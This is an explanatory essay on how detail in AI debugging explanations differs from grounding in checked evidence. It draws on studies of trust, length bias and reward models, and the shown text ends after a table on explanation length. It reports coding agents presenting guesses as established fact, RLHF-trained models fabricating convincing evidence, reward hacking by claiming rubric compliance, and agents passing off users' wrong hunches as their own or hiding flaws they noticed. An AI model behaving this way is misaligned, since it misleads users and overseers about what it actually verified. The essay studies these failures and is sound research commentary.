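# Explanation Detail and Grounding in AI Debugging Help

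## What makes a debugging explanation grounded?

Programmers now hand much of their debugging to AI assistants, which are language models with access to the programmer's code and, in many cases, to the tools that run it. The programmer describes what went wrong, and the assistant writes a diagnosis that explains why the program misbehaves, usually by naming a place in the code and a mechanism. A diagnosis may be a single sentence or several paragraphs that name files, line numbers, values and releases. The reader has to decide whether to act on it, often without having seen any of the work behind it, and even a long and exact diagnosis may not be based on anything the assistant looked at.

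### Five claims about a missing day

The following bug is invented. A shop's software prints a sales report for each month, and every report omits the month's last day, so that March stops at the 30th and April at the 29th. A programmer describes the problem to an AI assistant and some minutes later reads this:

> Line 42 of the date function excludes the upper bound of the range. This code runs when the monthly report loses its last day, and time zones are not involved. The last release introduced the bug. I fixed the comparison, and the tests now pass.

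The assistant based its claim about line 42 on reading the file. The line keeps a sale if its date falls on or after the start of the range and before the end, which anyone can confirm by opening the same file. Many programmers exclude the end date on purpose and pass in the first day of the next month, so the line is not a mistake in itself. The monthly report loses a day of sales only if it calls this function with the last day of the month as the end date.

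The assistant inferred that the report calls this function. It searched the code for the word "month", found a function that looked right, and never ran the report. Large programs often contain two pieces of code that do nearly the same job, and the report might get its dates from a database query somewhere else. Running the March report with a logging statement at line 42 would have shown whether it calls the function.

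The time-zone claim is also an inference. The assistant saw no time-zone conversion in the one file it opened, but another file could contain one. If the shop is in New York and its server keeps time in UTC, a sale late in the evening of 31 March is recorded as a sale on 1 April. This error would leave out late-evening sales on 31 March but not morning ones, so checking whether the noon sales are also missing would help to tell the two explanations apart.

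The claim that the last release introduced the fault is a guess, because the assistant did not open the version history, where it could have checked who last changed line 42 and when. A complaint this week makes a recent change plausible, but the line may be four years old, and the shop may only now have started reading its reports to the end.

The claim about the tests is true, since the assistant ran them and they passed. But they had also passed before the repair, because none of them covers the last day of a month.

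The reply states all five claims as fact. It has no "probably" before the guess and no "I read" before the line number, so a programmer who takes it at face value will trust the claim about the release as much as the one about the line in the file. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared real agents' reports with the records of their work and found the same fault, with hypotheses presented as established causes.

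### Detail, grounding and the record of the work

A debugging explanation is grounded to the extent that its claims are supported by what the assistant observed, such as code it read or a program it ran. Detail is the length and specificity of the explanation. For example, "line 42" is more specific than "somewhere in the date handling". A reader who has only the text can judge how detailed an explanation is, but not how well grounded it is.

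Grounding comes in degrees. The inference about time zones is slightly grounded, because the assistant looked at one relevant file. A checked claim meets a stricter standard because it rests on an observation that would probably have been different if the claim were false. The claim about line 42 is checked, because a line that included the upper bound would have read differently. "The tests now pass" is also checked, since failing tests would have shown up in the output, but the conclusion the programmer wants to draw from it, that the report now includes the last day, is unchecked.

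A coding agent is an AI system that can look things up for itself by reading files, editing code and running commands over many steps. Its language model only produces text, including commands. The software around the model, called the harness, executes those commands and records the results. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the outputs it received. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding agent sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. Each session alternates between the user's prompts and the agent's responses, and a response can contain many actions, including file reads, searches, edits and shell commands. Shell commands are the most common, making up more than 45% of all actions.

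At the end, the agent writes a work report, its account of what it found, changed and tested. The five-claim reply is a short work report. Its trajectory would contain a search, a file read, an edit and a run of the tests, but no run of the monthly report and no look at the version history. The harness keeps that record regardless of what the model's reply includes, so someone with both the reply and the trajectory could mark which claims have support. Few readers do this, and Yang and colleagues argue that the work report often becomes the main account of what an agent changed and established, both for the developer and for any later agent that takes over the job. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of a sample of 435 work reports.

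### Correct, grounded, faithful, persuasive

A diagnosis is correct if the program misbehaves for the stated reason, but it can be correct without being grounded. For example, an assistant might guess that somebody changed line 42 in the last release. Even if the version history confirms this, the guess was ungrounded because the assistant had no evidence for it when it wrote the explanation.

An explanation can also be grounded but wrong, though this is rarer. Suppose the assistant had run the March report on sample data and watched line 42 reject the 31st. That is good evidence, but in the shop's real data the 31st might be lost earlier, in a nightly copy that stops too soon, and never reach line 42.

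An explanation is faithful if it describes how the assistant reached its answer. Bugs in which a range stops one short are very common, so the assistant may have settled on that diagnosis as soon as it read the complaint, then opened the file to find a line that fitted. A reply that presented reading line 42 as the origin of the idea would then be unfaithful, even if the diagnosis was correct and the assistant reported the line accurately. Conversely, "I am guessing that the last release did this" is faithful but has no grounding. Yang and colleagues use the word differently, calling a report unfaithful when it contains false or unsupported claims about the agent's own actions and results. They compare claims with records, so their meaning is closer to grounding than to an accurate account of the model's reasoning.

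Persuasiveness is how readily readers accept an explanation, and it depends on the reader as much as on the text. Experimenters who ask people how convincing they find longer and shorter explanations are measuring only persuasiveness. To measure correctness and grounding, they also need to know which answers were right and what the assistant had observed.

### Trust, reliance and one calculation

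Research on programming tools has used the word "trust" loosely, and some researchers have measured it by counting how much generated code developers accept. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, object that trust is an attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the thing one trusts, and that acceptance also depends on other factors, including time pressure and the consequences of a mistake. They note that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants and adopt them anyway. Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, reviewed 18 papers on trust in language models for software engineering and found that five of them defined it. In their small survey of 25 people, many of them students, 60% either struggled to separate trust from trustworthiness or saw no distinction. One respondent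 took trust to mean being able to use the model's code directly, which doesn't separate believing in the code from using it.

It is better to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a reader's belief that the assistant is right, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is acting on the assistant's answer, whether or not the reader believes it. For example, a programmer with a deadline may ship the change to line 42 while doubting it. Over-reliance is accepting an answer that is wrong.

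Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers distinguish "well-grounded" trust, which matches the system's real performance, from "justified" trust, which rests on good evidence. A person can have either without the other. ("Well-grounded" here describes a reader's trust, not the grounding of a claim.) Baltes and colleagues give the example of someone who reads performance reports that turn out to be forgeries, and whose trust is therefore justified but far too high. A programmer who believes the release claim because the line number checked out is in a similar position, except that the evidence is genuine but supports a different claim.

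Programmers need explanations that help them accept correct diagnoses and reject wrong ones. Discrimination measures this as the acceptance rate for correct diagnoses minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. In a hypothetical test, an assistant produces 100 correct diagnoses and 100 wrong ones, which one group of programmers sees with short explanations and a comparable group sees with long ones.

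| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses accepted, of 100 | 60 | 75 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted, of 100 | 40 | 55 |
| Overall acceptance | 50% | 65% |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points |
| Right decisions, of 200 | 120 | 120 |

Acceptance rises by 15 points, but discrimination stays at 20. The programmers accept 15 more correct diagnoses and 15 more wrong ones, so they make the same number of right decisions as before, counting both correct diagnoses accepted and wrong ones rejected. A company that measured only acceptance would still conclude that the long explanations work, and the programmers might well agree.

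That last figure depends on the even split between right and wrong diagnoses. If 80 of every 100 diagnoses are correct, the same acceptance rates give 60 right decisions with short explanations and 69 with long ones, because accepting more often helps when most diagnoses are correct. The gain has little to do with the content of the explanations, since a notice telling programmers to accept more often could have produced it. The longer text did not help programmers tell which diagnoses were wrong. The number of wrong diagnoses they accept rises from 8 to 11, and whether the gain justifies that depends on how much harm a wrong repair does.

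### Who does the diagnosing now

These distinctions mattered less when an assistant suggested a line at a time and the programmer read every line. Agents now finish long tasks alone. METR, an evaluation organisation, estimates how long a task an agent can complete with a given reliability, based on the time human experts take. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities as also getting harder to measure. METR's estimate measures task difficulty, not the hours an agent works unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Still, a job that would take an expert two days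 involves many steps that the person who ordered it will never look at.

Use has grown too. Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted at least 55 minutes. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it or pushed back after about half of their prompts. Baumann and colleagues add that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that users typically discover errors only by inspecting the output. The developers in their study were early adopters who had opted in to logging, so other users may behave differently.

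*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best picture of how people ask for diagnoses. It studies chats with two in-editor assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, that developers saved to public code repositories between September 2024 and March 2026. After cleaning, the dataset contained 74,998 messages from 899 developers across 11,579 sessions. Three researchers defined 20 kinds of intent over four rounds of qualitative coding, and a language model then labelled every message. To test the labels, two researchers independently annotated 400 messages and settled their disagreements. The model's labels agreed well with theirs, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of 0.80.

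Reports of failure made up 24% of all messages, second only to requests to write or change code. Developers described a symptom in 14.8% of messages and pasted an error log in 8.8%, but seldom proposed a cause in the code. A third of all messages ran to 50 characters or fewer, and some follow-ups were as short as "still stuck" or "Nope, still gray." Tang and colleagues conclude that developers had come to report symptoms and leave the diagnosis to the assistant. In a cluster covering about a fifth of the longer sessions, failure reports dominated and grew more frequent as the session went on. Only 4% of messages asked the assistant to evaluate code or its output, and only 1.3% asked it to examine the program's behaviour when run. Tang and colleagues therefore worry that one system both produces the diagnosis and judges it, with no independent check on its errors.

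Tang and colleagues analysed what developers typed, so the data do not show that developers believed what they read. The logs also do not reliably record whether someone accepted an edit or read the code first. Two thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, so professional teams may work differently. The study also excluded command-line agents, which act more independently. A later analysis, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), includes them in a collection of 20,574 sessions.

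The terse messages can also be read more favourably. A developer who types "still stuck" has usually checked the repair by trying it on the running program and seeing it fail. This check catches repairs that visibly do nothing. In the invented case, it would catch a repair that left the March report still stopping at the 30th. It would not test the claim that the last release introduced the fault, so someone could still undo a release that had not caused the fault, long after the missing day had come back.

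## Why does detail suggest checking, and how can an assistant produce it without any?

When a colleague diagnoses a bug, "line 42 of the date function drops the upper bound" is rightly more convincing than "something in the date handling", because the colleague would be unlikely to know about line 42 without opening the file. Readers judge an AI assistant's diagnoses the same way, but the assistant can write the specific diagnosis as easily as the vague one, whether or not it has opened the file.

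### Detail as a costly signal

The economist Michael Spence described this kind of inference in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can see how much schooling an applicant has, but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's simplest example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½, and it teaches neither group anything useful. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

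A less productive worker who gets y units of schooling is left with 2 − y, which is more than the 1 available without schooling only if y is below 1. A more productive worker is left with 2 − y/2, which is more than 1 as long as y is below 2. If employers ask for 1.5 units, only the more productive workers will get them, so employers are right to read schooling as a sign of productivity. This requires schooling to cost less for the workers who have the quality employers want, not just to be expensive.

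A detailed diagnosis from a colleague suggests that they checked the code, because checking is easier than inventing convincing details. Someone who has traced a bug to line 42 can write the explanation in two minutes from what is on the screen. Someone who hasn't looked would have to invent a file, a line and a mechanism that a reader who knows the code would believe, and would look foolish if caught. A language model can write either kind of explanation in seconds, and it has no reputation among colleagues to lose.

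### The same inference by Bayes' rule

Suppose a colleague investigates half of the bugs people bring her and guesses at the rest. She writes a detailed diagnosis for 90% of the bugs she investigates and 20% of those she guesses at. Out of 100 diagnoses, 45 are detailed and checked, and 10 are detailed and unchecked. The probability that she checked a detailed diagnosis is therefore 45/55, or 82%, compared with 50% for her diagnoses overall. By Bayes' rule, detail multiplies the odds that she checked by 90/20, or 4.5. She checked only 5 of her 45 short diagnoses, or 11%, so a short diagnosis suggests that she guessed.

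Now suppose an assistant also checks half the time but writes in detail 95% of the time, whether or not it checked. The ratio is 1, so the probability that it checked stays at 50% after the reader sees the detail. A reader who treats the reply as if the colleague had written it will put that probability at 82%.

Assistants may still check often. If one checks nine diagnoses in ten, readers can be 90% confident that it checked any given diagnosis. But they should be equally confident about short and long replies, so detail does not help them identify the diagnoses it did not check.

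Some details are evidence of checking. An assistant that quotes line 42 of a private file word for word has almost certainly read it, and the reader can compare the quotation with the file. But a mechanism such as "the comparison excludes the upper bound, so the last day falls out" would fit thousands of programs, so an assistant could offer it without reading the user's code.

Length could even count slightly against a reply. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models used more words when they were uncertain and their wordier answers were often less accurate. Borisov and colleagues gave 76 models 304 prompts that needed only a very short answer, including requests for a single command. The typical excess length differed about tenfold between models, so a reply's length may depend more on which model wrote it than on how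 much work went into it. However, the study measured surplus characters, which are different from specific details such as file names or line numbers.

### What cheap text did to cover letters

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that written proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com had lost much of their value as a signal. Workers on the site apply with a price and a short proposal. The economists used a language model to score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely it addressed the job post, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it.

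Before language models were widely used, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, and employers rewarded them for it. A proposal tailored one standard deviation better than average helped a worker as much as cutting the price by about $26. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with it averaged 155 words and a tailoring score of 11.9, compared with 89 words and 5.2 in the earlier period. Among the tool-written proposals, the ones workers spent longer on tended to score lower. Across all proposals, the value of a better score fell to about $15, and the score no longer predicted whether the hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, although time spent still did.

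Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million applications on the same platform. After the tool arrived, the association between a tailored letter and an employer's reply fell by 52%. It fell by about 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers could not directly see who had used it, so workers who did their own tailoring lost credit too. Employers gave more weight to workers' past reviews, and experienced employers discounted tailoring the most. Overall hiring and job completion did not detectably change.

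So readers can learn to discount a signal that has become easy to produce. But these employers received about 50 applications per job and later saw how the work turned out. A programmer reads one diagnosis at a time and, if the repair works, may never find out that the claim about the last release was false. A programmer who does learn to discount detail may also discount it when it comes from a colleague who did check.

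### More claims, more ways to be wrong

A detailed diagnosis makes more claims than a vague one, and it is correct only if all of them are true. If a reply makes five independent claims, each 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the claims aren't independent, that chance can be as high as 90%, when they are either all true or all false, or as low as 50%, when no two can be false at once.

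People often judge a claim more likely when it includes more detail, although adding detail can't make it more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, a woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They found that 85% of the students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. They also asked 115 professional forecasters about events in the coming year. One group's average estimate of the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations was 0.14%. Another group's estimate for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension was 0.47%. The invasion supplied a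 reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe but less likely to be true. Adding "the last release introduced the bug" to an explanation of the missing day has the same effect.

How often people make this error depends on the wording of the question. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about heart attacks, 65% made it if they were estimating percentages, but only 25% did if they were estimating how many of 100 men fitted each description. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999) argued that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which would make the Linda answer less foolish than it looks.

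Trusting a detailed explanation can also be reasonable because detail from a colleague makes it more likely that she checked, even though each extra claim makes the whole account less likely to be true. To compare these effects, suppose that each claim is 98% likely to be true if the writer checked and 70% likely if not, and that the claims are otherwise independent. The detailed replies contain five claims and the short ones contain one.

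| | Colleague | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Writer checked, given a detailed reply | 82% | 50% |
| All five claims true | 77% | 54% |
| Writer checked, given a short reply | 11% | 50% |
| The single claim true | 73% | 84% |

With these invented figures, the colleague's five claims together are more likely to be true than her one bare claim, so it is sensible to prefer her detailed story. The order reverses for the assistant, so a reader who still prefers detail will choose the account that is less likely to be right.

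### Details, reasons and mechanisms

Several experiments suggest that people respond to the form of an explanation even when its content adds nothing. In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom* (1989), Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus had mock jurors read about a robbery and murder trial. Jurors were more inclined to judge the defendant guilty when the prosecution's eyewitness remembered trivial details, even details unrelated to the culprit. They seem to have reasoned that a witness who remembers small things must have been paying attention. But in an earlier experiment with a staged theft, Gary Wells and Michael Leippe (1981) found that witnesses who correctly identified the thief tended to remember less about the surroundings, perhaps because they had been looking at his face.

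Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter ask people at a photocopier whether she could go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush, and 93% agreed when she gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When she had 20 pages, the empty reason did no better than the bare request (24% each), while the real one got 42%. The study had only 120 people across six conditions, and when Valerie Folkes (1985) repeated the experiment with other reasons, she found that people did consider what the reason was, even for small favours. The 1978 result is therefore weak support for the idea that people will accept any reason, and the 20-page condition suggests that they consider reasons more carefully when more is at stake.

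The closest parallel to a technical diagnosis is in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), by Deena Weisberg and colleagues. They gave people good and circular explanations of psychological findings, with or without a sentence of irrelevant brain science. On a scale from −3 to +3, people without training rated the circular explanations −0.73 on average without the brain science and +0.16 with it. Their ratings of the good explanations barely rose. Students taking a neuroscience course also rated the circular explanations higher when they included brain science, but experts did not.

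The added sentence about the brain also made the explanations longer. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested length and neuroscience separately and found that each independently made explanations more satisfying to readers. Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) tried repeatedly to reproduce a related finding, that pictures of brains make an article more convincing, and found little or no effect.

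Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips and locks, write out step by step how the devices worked, then rate themselves again. The ratings fell, but they hardly fell when the subject was a procedure or the plot of a film, so people overrate their grasp of mechanisms in particular. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Later researchers found it for political policies too, although Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) could not reproduce the further claim that explaining a policy makes people's views more moderate.

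A reader of a diagnosis is like those participants before they wrote anything. The reader feels they understand how the date reaches line 42 and fails the comparison, and nothing has made them notice that the account doesn't establish whether the report calls that function at all. None of these experiments involved software or AI, so experiments that vary the length of AI explanations are a more direct test.

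### How a preference for length gets into the model

Developers usually train assistants partly on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, is trained on many such choices to give each answer a score, so that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 is the logistic function of the difference in scores, s₁ − s₂. The developers then adjust the assistant to produce answers that score highly. If raters lean towards longer answers, the reward model learns to score length, and the assistant can raise its score by writing more. If the reward model receives only the text of a diagnosis, it cannot give the assistant a higher score for opening the file.

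People often prefer the longer answer. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), human judges preferred concise answers to a reference model's answers in 11% of cases, and detailed answers in 62%. But people do not seem to like padding. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or jargon, while keeping the rest as constant as they could. The features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36). Models picked the wordier version about 60% of the time.

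The same models also favoured vague answers that touched on many points over specific ones that covered few, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. So they seem to reward apparent coverage more than specificity. People seem to want length when it adds information, but this preference gives them little protection when they read a diagnosis, because an invented commit number looks as informative as a real one.

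Language models now do much of this judging, and many of them also favour longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when human annotators called two answers equal and the AI judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 69% of the time. The bias varies by model, and two of the smaller judges favoured length slightly less than people did. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that medical answers twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on a rubric, though the longer answers may also have been better.

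*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the two possibilities by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. All five judges could recognise the complete answer when the alternative had been cut, and a Claude model marked the filler down. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) ran a stricter test on judges of answers about images, using cases where the more informative answer was wrong. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases, but did barely better than guessing when it was misleading in half of them.

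A test designer can remove the effect of length from the final score. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's past decisions:

P(model preferred) = logistic( quality + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + difficulty )

The quality term compares the model with the reference model, and the difficulty term accounts for some instructions suiting one of them better. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is its standard deviation, and φ measures how strongly length influences the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. Setting Δ to zero removes the length term, and averaging the remaining prediction over all 805 instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

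Before the correction, one GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, those rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between the model ranking and a large public vote from 0.94 to 0.98.

The length correction can overshoot, because some of what a longer answer adds is useful. Human judges preferred the concise answers only 11% of the time, but the length-controlled rate for those answers was 35%. The correction also doesn't adjust for specificity. If two diagnoses are equally long and only one contains an invented line number, the length difference Δ is already zero, so there is nothing to correct.

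### Training that made wrong answers convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on where such training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can lead. The researchers trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten to judge each program. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% for the stories (using a reward model trained on general preferences) and from 29.6% to 47.9% for the programs.

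After training, the story model was better at fabricating evidence. In one case it made up a quotation full of dollar figures, and the evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." In the programming task, people judged the code itself, so that half of the study provides little evidence about explanations.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its set-up had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the time the remaining text did not contain the answer. The reward model never saw the story. When they gave the full text to both the model being trained and the reward model, and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy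 from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy as it had in the original study. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on people's approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how far this experiment shows that happening under ordinary training.

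The experiment's faults make it relevant to grounding in a way that Wen and colleagues did not intend. Their model could not look up the answer, and its grader could not tell whether it had done so, so training could improve little besides how convincing the details were. An assistant is in much the same position when it diagnoses a bug from a description and the grader reads only the diagnosis.

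Newer training methods replace the general preference with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover, and an AI judge checks answers against it. This helps only if the rubric lists the right things. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model this way and compared it with the untrained version. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they applied the rubric, but the same class of judges preferred the untrained version when they assessed the answers as a whole. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness or factual errors.

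*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a case closer to a false claim of checking. As training went on, one model increasingly wrote that its answer met the rubric, even when the answer lacked the derivation or explanation the task called for, and the judge could still give it high marks. The fix was to instruct the judge to ignore such statements and quote the passage that satisfied each point. That would not be enough for a diagnosis, because a judge can quote "I ran the March report" from a reply even if the assistant never ran it.

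### The user's own hunch, handed back

Detail can also come from the person asking. A programmer might type, "The monthly report is missing a day. I think the last release broke it." The assistant might take this idea from the question and, without testing it, reply that the last release introduced the bug, adding a version number and a mechanism. The reply would look like a second opinion, but it would only repeat the programmer's guess with more detail.

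In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far such hunches mislead AI agents. They added a wrong suggestion to each task in existing agent tests. For SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from public software projects, they had a language model study the correct fix and then propose a plausible wrong file, change or cause. The suggestion always began with "I think" and sounded confident. It replaced any suggestion in the original report, and 298 of the 500 reports had one. Hunches are thus common in formal bug reports, even though Tang and colleagues found that developers seldom propose a cause when chatting with an assistant.

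| SWE-bench Verified | Solved without the wrong hunch | Solved with it | Previously solved tasks that now failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 75.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 64.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% | 71.4% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% | 70.8% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 68.8% | 16.6% |

The last column probably overstates the harm a little, because agents' results vary between runs and some of those tasks would have failed on a second attempt anyway. Results on other tests varied more widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost half its score on a set of command-line tasks, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored slightly higher with the wrong hunches on a harder set of programming problems.

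The agents took about as many steps with the wrong hunch as without it, so an agent can look just as busy when it is working on the wrong theory. Agents that explicitly went along with the hunch had usually accepted it without examining it. One wrote, "The description correctly points out that the problem stems from uniq's list-based fallback."

Some agents presented the user's wrong suggestion as their own idea. In one task the user suggested changing the "stack" method in a particular file, and the agent later wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself". Wu and colleagues used a language model to classify such statements and found that the share presenting the wrong idea as the agent's own was more than twice as high when the user had suggested it as when nobody had. These statements come from the agents' output as they worked, and the study did not measure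 how detailed the final explanations were or whether anyone believed them. But a reader who sees "my gut feeling" in a reply has no reason to suspect that the agent is repeating a user's suggestion.

An agent can also notice the mistake and fail to mention it. In simulated customer-service conversations, the private reasoning of three Gemini models identified the flaw in the user's suggestion in 92% of cases on average. In 23% to 34% of those cases, depending on the model, the replies to the user never mentioned it.

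Running the program offers some protection against wrong suggestions. When Wu and colleagues ordered two of the models to follow the user's suggestions exactly, they still solved 50% and 61% of the SWE-bench tasks, because failing tests led them to abandon the wrong approach. A general warning that users may be mistaken helped less, leaving Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.6%, no better than before, and raising Gemini 3.5 Flash by two points. Telling the models exactly which suggestion was wrong brought both back to about their original scores, but a programmer who knew the suggestion was wrong would not have made it.

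## Do longer explanations raise trust when accuracy stays the same?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of explanation length most directly. Participants saw AI answers with longer or shorter explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

### The same answer in nine words or a hundred

The answers came from three language models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering subjects from high-school physics to professional exams, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The 179 participants were members of the public in the United States, about 60 for each model, and each judged 40 answers.

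The researchers varied length through the prompt. With no instruction about length, the median explanation was 64 to 115 words long, depending on the model. When they told the model to use as few words as possible, the median fell to between 24 and 34. The shortest replies were a single sentence of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]," with no reasoning. Replies of each length came in three versions, which sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Each question appeared in all nine versions, shown to different people, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the differences between versions.

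Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in the bare answers. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure the strength of this evidence but not the size of the effect. The factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the data are 25 times as likely if length makes a difference as if it doesn't. For short explanations against bare answers, the factor was over 100.

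Discrimination here is the chance that a participant rated a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. If participants could only accept or reject answers, accepting correct ones 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones would give 0.60. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations, which gave a hundred words of reasoning, and 0.57 with bare answers, which added only a statement of certainty unrelated to whether the answer was right. The Bayes factor (0.23) moderately favours no difference between the two.

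The experiment did not isolate length completely. A bare answer gives no reason, a short explanation usually gives one, and a long explanation gives more reasons and often more specific ones. Most participants were also poorly placed to judge the reasons. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer is that they then have the same velocity. One short explanation justified this with the false claim that velocity is "conserved in collisions". Momentum is conserved, but a reader needs some physics to notice the error. When participants gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right slightly less often than the AI.

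The models' internal probabilities contained information that the explanations left out. In a separate experiment with 122 people and unmodified explanations, participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60 on the same measure of discrimination, while the models' probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed the nine-version experiment, keeping only the replies whose stated certainty matched the model's internal probability. Discrimination improved, though it had not improved when explanations were made longer. Participants' own answers got no more accurate, because people who suspected that the AI was wrong still didn't know the correct answer.

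### Padding a text that people wrote

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, separated length from content more cleanly, although they used text written by people. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating the reviewer's summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out multiple-choice ratings as sentences. Then 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the conference, or supervised such reviews, each rated either the original or the padded version of one review, with the paper in front of them.

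The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale of quality. Padding also raised raters' agreement that "Evaluations made in the review are well supported" by 0.31 points on a five-point scale, although none of the added text supported any of the evaluations. The raters were experts who write such reviews themselves, and they still judged the longer ones better supported. The largest rise, 0.83 points, was for covering everything required, which is easier to understand because a pasted abstract resembles coverage.

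The experiment used a small selection of ten reviews, and rating a review is different from accepting an answer. It also can't show how padding affects readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the reviews were not right or wrong in the way a diagnosis is.

### Was medium length best?

A smaller study found that people did best with explanations of medium length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 items adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, a critical-thinking test that many employers use. Each item came with GPT-5's step-by-step analysis and yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether the response was correct. Seven responses were wrong. The 15 responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length afterwards.

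| Length of response | Wrong responses detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% |

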